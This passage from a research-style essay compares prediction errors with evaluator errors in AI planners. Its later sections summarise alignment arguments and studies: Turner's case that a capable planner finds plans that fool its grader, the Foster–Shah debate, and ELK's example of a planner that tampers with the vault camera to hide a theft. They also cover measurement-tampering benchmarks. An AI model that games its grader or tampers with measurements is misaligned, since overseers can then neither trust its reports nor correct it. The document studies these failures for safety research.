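Both studies compare their agents with one that explores the real pages by tree search. In each study, the tree-search agent beat the GPT-4o agent that used simulated pages by only 2.6 percentage points (26.2% against 23.6%, and 19.2% against 16.6%). The agents differ in other ways too, but such a small gap suggests that better predictions of the next page would have prevented few of the failures of the agents that used simulated pages.

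Some newer agents use separate networks for prediction and evaluation. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes DreamPhase, which predicts compressed future states and scores the resulting futures with a learned value function.

### Agents given an exact simulator

A planner can do worse with bad predictions than a simple rule does with no world model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a planner that tries every short sequence of actions in a small simulated environment. The planner scored 7.5 both with the true dynamics and with a world model written as program code. It scored 0 when a language model predicted the next states, while a simple rule without a world model scored 5.0. Wrong predictions may not explain the whole drop, because the search with the language model was one step shorter and unreadable replies counted as predictions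 of no change.

Exact predictions help less reliably when a language model decides how to use them. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models previews of what each action would do in four Atari games. The previews came either from the model's own predictions, which seldom put the player in exactly the right place, or from the real game. Previews from the real game led to a better result in only 6 of the 20 combinations of game and model, an equal result in 11 and a worse result in 3. Each result comes from a single run, and five of the ties come from a skiing game in which both kinds of preview led to a score of zero.

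In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues let nine models test actions in an exact copy of the environment. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-4o's average fell from 40% to 36%, and GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

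The predictions were exact, so prediction error can't explain these losses. Qian and colleagues describe agents that kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulation results. The test itself may have caused part of the loss, because each simulated action used up one of a limited number of turns.

### One model in every role

*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Uni-Plan, which uses a single network for every part of the planner. The network can read and produce both text and images. It proposes actions in words, draws the scene each would lead to, and estimates how many steps remain to the goal. It also checks each prediction by inferring an action from the current and predicted scenes, and discards the prediction if that action differs from the planned one. This is similar to Tian and colleagues' round-trip check.

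Sun and colleagues sort some of Uni-Plan's failures into dynamics errors and value errors. One dynamics error occurred in a task of rearranging blocks on a table. The predicted image left out an object, so the planner kept moving other objects to where that object was. One value error occurred in a maze, where the network gave the best score to a move that brought the character closer to the goal, although traps blocked every path from there. They don't report how common each kind was, but they found that value errors were frequent when the network had little training data.

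Another experiment on the block task gives a better idea of how much the predictions mattered:

| Plans kept at each step | Actions tried for each plan | Success with the self-check | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 63% | 25% |

Widening the search more than doubled success with the check but barely increased it without the check. In the widest search, the check removed about half of the failures. Most of this gain probably comes from better predictions, since Sun and colleagues also found that the check made predictions more accurate. The check may also prevent some evaluator errors by keeping strange images from reaching the value function.

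The check works even though the same network made the predictions. Inferring an action from two images is a different task from generating the second image, so the network will not necessarily make the same mistake in both.

### False success in generated video

Robotics researchers also use video models as simulators, to train a policy or estimate how often it would succeed. They can then use a success classifier to check whether a generated video shows a completed task. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a video that is coherent from frame to frame and one that keeps the underlying world consistent.

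For example, a video might show a cup rising with a gripper that never touched it. The classifier would correctly report that the cup was lifted in the video, so the false success comes from the prediction. If the video correctly shows the gripper missing the cup, but the gripper blocks the cup from view and the classifier reports a grasp, the error comes from the evaluator.

Running the same attempts on a real robot can separate the video model's errors from the classifier's. Suppose the classifier counts 80 successes in 100 generated videos and 60 in recordings of the 100 real attempts, but only 50 of the real attempts succeeded. Of the 30 excess successes counted in the generated videos, the video model accounts for 20 and the classifier for 10. Researchers should also compare the attempts one by one, because false successes and false failures can cancel in the totals.

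Sun and colleagues compared Uni-Plan with Video Language Planning, which uses a video generator for predictions and a separate model for proposals and scores. On a task with real objects, Uni-Plan succeeded 63% of the time and Video Language Planning 43%. On two navigation tasks from World-in-World, a benchmark that tests world models by using them to act, Uni-Plan led by 4 points. Sun and colleagues attribute its larger lead on the object task to its check on predictions. The two systems also use different networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using video.

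### Errors that the predictor and the judge share

When the same model predicts outcomes and judges them, a single error can affect both steps. Suppose a language model wrongly treats a shop's products as sorted by price, cheapest first. Asked to buy the cheapest lamp, it predicts that the first lamp on the page will be the cheapest, and then judges that buying this lamp completes the task. WebDreamer instructs the judge to allow for unrealistic predictions, but that won't help if the judge makes the same mistake.

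If the real page shows the prices, the judge will score the real outcome correctly. Under the split, the whole failure then counts as prediction error, even though an independent judge might have prevented it by rejecting the false prediction.

Correlation also makes the errors larger in total. If prediction error has standard deviation $\sigma_p$, evaluator error has $\sigma_e$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the total error is

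$$
\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_e .
$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the world model's and evaluator's errors were independent, with variances of 0.5 and 0.1. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's true worth falls from 2.56 to 2.32, and the disappointment rises from 1.54 to 2.22. Perfecting only the world model would remove 86% of this disappointment, and perfecting only the evaluator would remove 40%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either change also removes the extra error caused by the correlation.

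An agent's design can encourage such correlations. WMA's simulator receives the user's goal along with the page and the action, so its predictions can lean towards success. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) instructs its simulator to predict results truthfully, including bad ones, but if an action plausibly advances the goal, the simulator must "predict the productive page it produces". *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a language model trained to simulate environments, and its reasoning before a prediction sometimes discusses the evaluator's intent.

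Separate networks can share errors too, as reward models trained on the same ratings do. Qian and colleagues tested an agent that answered questions about images and wrote requests to a separate video model. When the agent's first guess was wrong, its request could lead the video model to generate a plausible video that seemed to confirm the guess.

Little evidence exists yet on how much harm is done by errors that the simulator and judge share. WebDreamer worked best when GPT-4o was both simulator and judge. WMA did slightly better with a judge built on the same Llama model as its simulator than with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Neither result isolates the effect of sharing, because the quality of the simulator or judge also changed. A cleaner test would compare all four simulator-judge pairings of two equally capable models to see whether the mixed pairs do better.

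In some systems, the same model output serves as both prediction and evaluation. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes methods that train a model to propose AI research experiments, using another language model's predictions of the results as rewards. If the measured result is what the researchers care about, prediction error and evaluator error are the same quantity.

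The paper's method runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the real results to the records the predicting model reads. This provides corrections where the winner's curse is strongest. A related method, WMRL, uses real results to rescale the predictions without changing their order, so it can't correct a wrong choice within a given set of proposals. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse has the same limitation.

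## Why the source of the error matters for oversight

Developers can repair whichever part of a planner causes most of its failures, as long as they can recognize those failures. If the planner is more capable than they are, they may not be able to. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have debated whether such a planner would correct its own errors. The answer may differ for prediction errors and evaluator errors.

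### Plans that fool the grader

Alex Turner argued in 2022, in an essay with Garrett Baker, against building an AI from an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. The grader takes in a plan and returns a score, so it includes both the world model and the evaluator. The argument runs as follows:

1. The actor's only goal is to find the plan with the highest rating.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no grader that people can build will rate all of them correctly.
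3. Some bad plans will therefore get higher ratings than any good plan.
4. A capable enough actor will find one of these bad plans and choose it.

Turner's main example is an AI whose job is to make diamonds. Suppose the grader predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds with a simple formula. The actor may find a plan whose outcome the grader predicts wrongly, which is a prediction error, or a plan that actually produces something the formula wrongly counts as diamonds, which is an evaluator error. Turner doesn't think human judges would solve the problem. Even if they spent 5,000 years thinking about each plan, some long sequence of actions might impair their minds and make them report a huge number.

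The argument depends on some ratings being far too high. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans and normally distributed errors, a longer search increased disappointment but still led to better choices. Turner is describing much larger errors. In one illustration, a boy wants only a high rating from his mother for working hard. Real hard work earns an 8 or a 9, but according to his model of her mind, a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would earn 10 million.

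On Wall, CEM found working plans and then lost them, which supports the argument, as do the attacks on defended Go programs. But CEM lost no working plans on PushT with DINO-WM, so an imperfect grader can be good enough for a particular search. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Both forecasts concern systems much more capable than any in these experiments.

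The argument also doesn't cover every program that scores plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't searching for whatever would get the highest possible rating. A grader that gives a point to one approved plan and nothing to any other can't be exploited, but Turner notes that such a grader works only for plans that people could have specified themselves.

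### Separating the predictor from the scorer

In the comments on Turner's argument, Charles Foster considered a grader with one part that predicts a plan's outcome and another that scores that outcome. An agent could then aim to maximize either the score of the predicted outcome, $\hat U(\hat o)$, or the score of the real outcome, $\hat U(o)$.

If the agent's goal is a high predicted score, a prediction error that raises the score helps it, so Foster expects it to look for such errors in its own predictor. If its goal is a high score for the real outcome, the same error hurts it, because the plan will turn out worse than the agent expected. This agent therefore has a reason to check its predictions, but no reason to correct the scorer, which it treats as right by definition. If the scorer counts quartz as diamond, the agent succeeds by its own standard when it makes quartz.

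The people who built the agent care about the true worth of the outcome, $U(o)$. The example with 1,000 plans shows how a repair affects all three quantities. The table gives averages for the winning plan:

| Repair | Predicted score | Original evaluator's score for the real outcome | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.82 | 2.56 |
| Perfect world model | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Perfect evaluator | 3.97 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

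Both repairs make the outcome better for people but lower the predicted score, so an agent that maximizes this score would choose neither. An agent that instead judges real outcomes by its original evaluator gains 0.58 from a perfect world model but loses 0.17 from a perfect evaluator.

Foster's claim that a capable agent would behave this way rests on argument. The experiments can't confirm it because none of their planners decides which of its own parts to repair. CEM maximizes the predicted score, and researchers or a fixed training procedure determine when the world model learns from real outcomes.

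The claim also assumes that the agent treats its standard as final. Another commenter described an agent that treats its evaluator as a rough estimate of an ideal one. This agent could work out that a very wide search would turn up plans that its evaluator overrates, so it would avoid such a search and welcome a better evaluator. But someone has to specify what the evaluator estimates, and another commenter objected that people don't know this even for their own values.

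### Mistakes in instilled values

Turner proposes training an agent to want diamonds instead of high ratings. Such an agent would try to avoid plans that fool its own judgement, because it would expect them to produce few diamonds. Turner also thinks the agent's values would not have to be perfect. Two people obsessed with diamonds may prefer different colours, but both would make diamonds if they had the power.

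Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that agents with instilled values face the same problem in a different form. A capable AI selects its plans very strongly for something, whether a rating or a value, and the results can be bad if that differs from what people want. In one of Shah's examples, the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward a plan that produces the pictures, so the agent learns to want pictures. In another, the trainers reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent later fills the universe with quartz.

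Foster replied that a design with a grader needs both an agent that pursues high ratings and a grader that the agent can't fool, whereas an agent with instilled values needs only the right values. Shah answered that both designs depend on judging the AI's plans accurately. People who can't do this during training will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a reliable grader.

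Shah acknowledged that this argument is loose. Solving 80% of the problem of judging plans might be enough to instil good values, while building a grader that can withstand a search might require solving more than 99% of it. Shah and Foster eventually agreed that neither design is obviously better, although Foster still found instilled values more promising. Shah leaned towards graders for cases where people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can favour plans that help them find out.

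Separating prediction errors from evaluator errors explains part of this disagreement. Turner and Foster see an advantage in an agent that wants diamonds, because it has no reason to exploit its own prediction errors. Shah's examples are evaluator errors, in which the agent correctly predicts that it will get pictures or quartz. None of the experiments compared an agent that pursues ratings with one that has instilled values, so this debate also rests on argument rather than experimental evidence.

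### What observation can correct

When an agent carries out a plan, a wrong prediction conflicts with what happens. The world model can be trained on the difference without anyone judging whether the outcome was good. An error in the evaluator produces no such conflict. If an agent values quartz as highly as diamond, it will record a success when it predicts quartz and then observes it.

On the Wall task, running the plans exposed the world model's error. But retraining DINO-WM on the real outcomes of its own plans did not close the gap between predicted and real costs. A program may also avoid the situations that would reveal its error, and if a plan does irreversible harm, correcting the error afterwards cannot undo it.

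Observation can correct many evaluator errors too. A value function predicts future reward, so experience can reveal its errors, as long as the program tries the actions that the function overrates. In TwoRoom, Singh could check the distance between encodings against the agent's true position.

In each of these cases, researchers had a better standard to check the evaluator against, such as the task's reward or its definition of success. In the best-of-n experiments, it was a large reward model. If the best available standard is wrong, researchers have nothing better to check it against. Nearly all measured evaluator errors are of the kind researchers can check, so these measurements are weak evidence about errors in the standard itself.

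### What an overseer can see in advance

Some plans are too dangerous to try, so an overseer has to approve or reject them beforehand. If the overseer sees only predicted outcomes, a false prediction of success can look exactly like a true one. Even someone with perfect judgement would then have to rate both plans the same.

This follows from logic alone, but it also matters in practice. On Wall and Cube, some failed plans looked like successes. Other false predictions are easier to catch. An overseer who knows that walls are solid can reject a predicted path through one, and anyone can see that a humanoid should not float in midair.

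An overseer can judge a plan better with more information than its predicted outcome. The round-trip check, for example, also uses the planned actions. Shah would also show the overseer the reasoning behind the plan, or even the model's whole training history. Suppose an AI proposes to make a DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Someone who reads only the finished plan may have no idea what the sequence does, but the process that produced the plan probably used information about its effects.

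Access to the planner's reasoning helps the overseer if the planner has correct information that the overseer lacks. It helps less if the world model is wrong, because the reasoning may be sound but start from a false prediction.

Accurate predictions also help an overseer catch evaluator errors. An overseer who sees a correct forecast that a plan will fill the universe with quartz can reject the plan before it starts, even though the agent's evaluator rates it highly. Better world models can therefore make oversight easier without improving the evaluator, provided that the forecast shows what matters.

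### The tampered camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people judge the plan by whether the diamond appears in the predicted video. A search could find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond but passes this check by leaving a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

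Suppose a safe diamond is worth 100 points and a stolen one 0. The evaluator gives both the predicted video and the real video a score of 100, because the prediction was accurate. But the diamond was stolen, so the true value is 0, and the entire 100-point error comes from the evaluator. If researchers gave the planner the true dynamics, it would still choose this plan, and checking the same camera afterwards would not reveal the theft.

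That result depends on treating the video as the outcome. If the outcome is instead the state of the vault, the source of the error depends on what the world model represents internally. If the model represents the diamond as gone, its prediction is right and the error is in the evaluator, which uses only the video. If the model represents the diamond as still there, it has made a prediction error that doesn't show up in the video.

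An agent that wants the diamond to appear on camera has no reason to avoid this plan, while one that wants the diamond itself to stay in the vault has reason to avoid it and to protect the camera, since tampering would spoil its own information. The overseer cannot tell from the video which of these agents it has.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider how people could find out what the world model represents by training a "reporter", an additional network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that honestly translates what the model represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer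 matters most. They consider several ways to favour the honest reporter and describe how each could fail.

Later experiments tested easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of how well a method separates true from false statements, the best classifier recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

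*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem closer to the vault example. In its four text datasets, several measurements can all indicate success either because the desired outcome occurred or because the measurements were tampered with. The paper's detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left substantial room for improvement.

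These experiments show that a model's internal activity can contain usable information that does not appear in its outputs or measurements. They did not test whether a detector still works when a planner searches for ways around it. Turner's argument applies here because if an agent's goal is to make the reporter output that the diamond is safe, the reporter has become the grader. Turner therefore included this design, even with an honest reporter, among those that researchers should give up.
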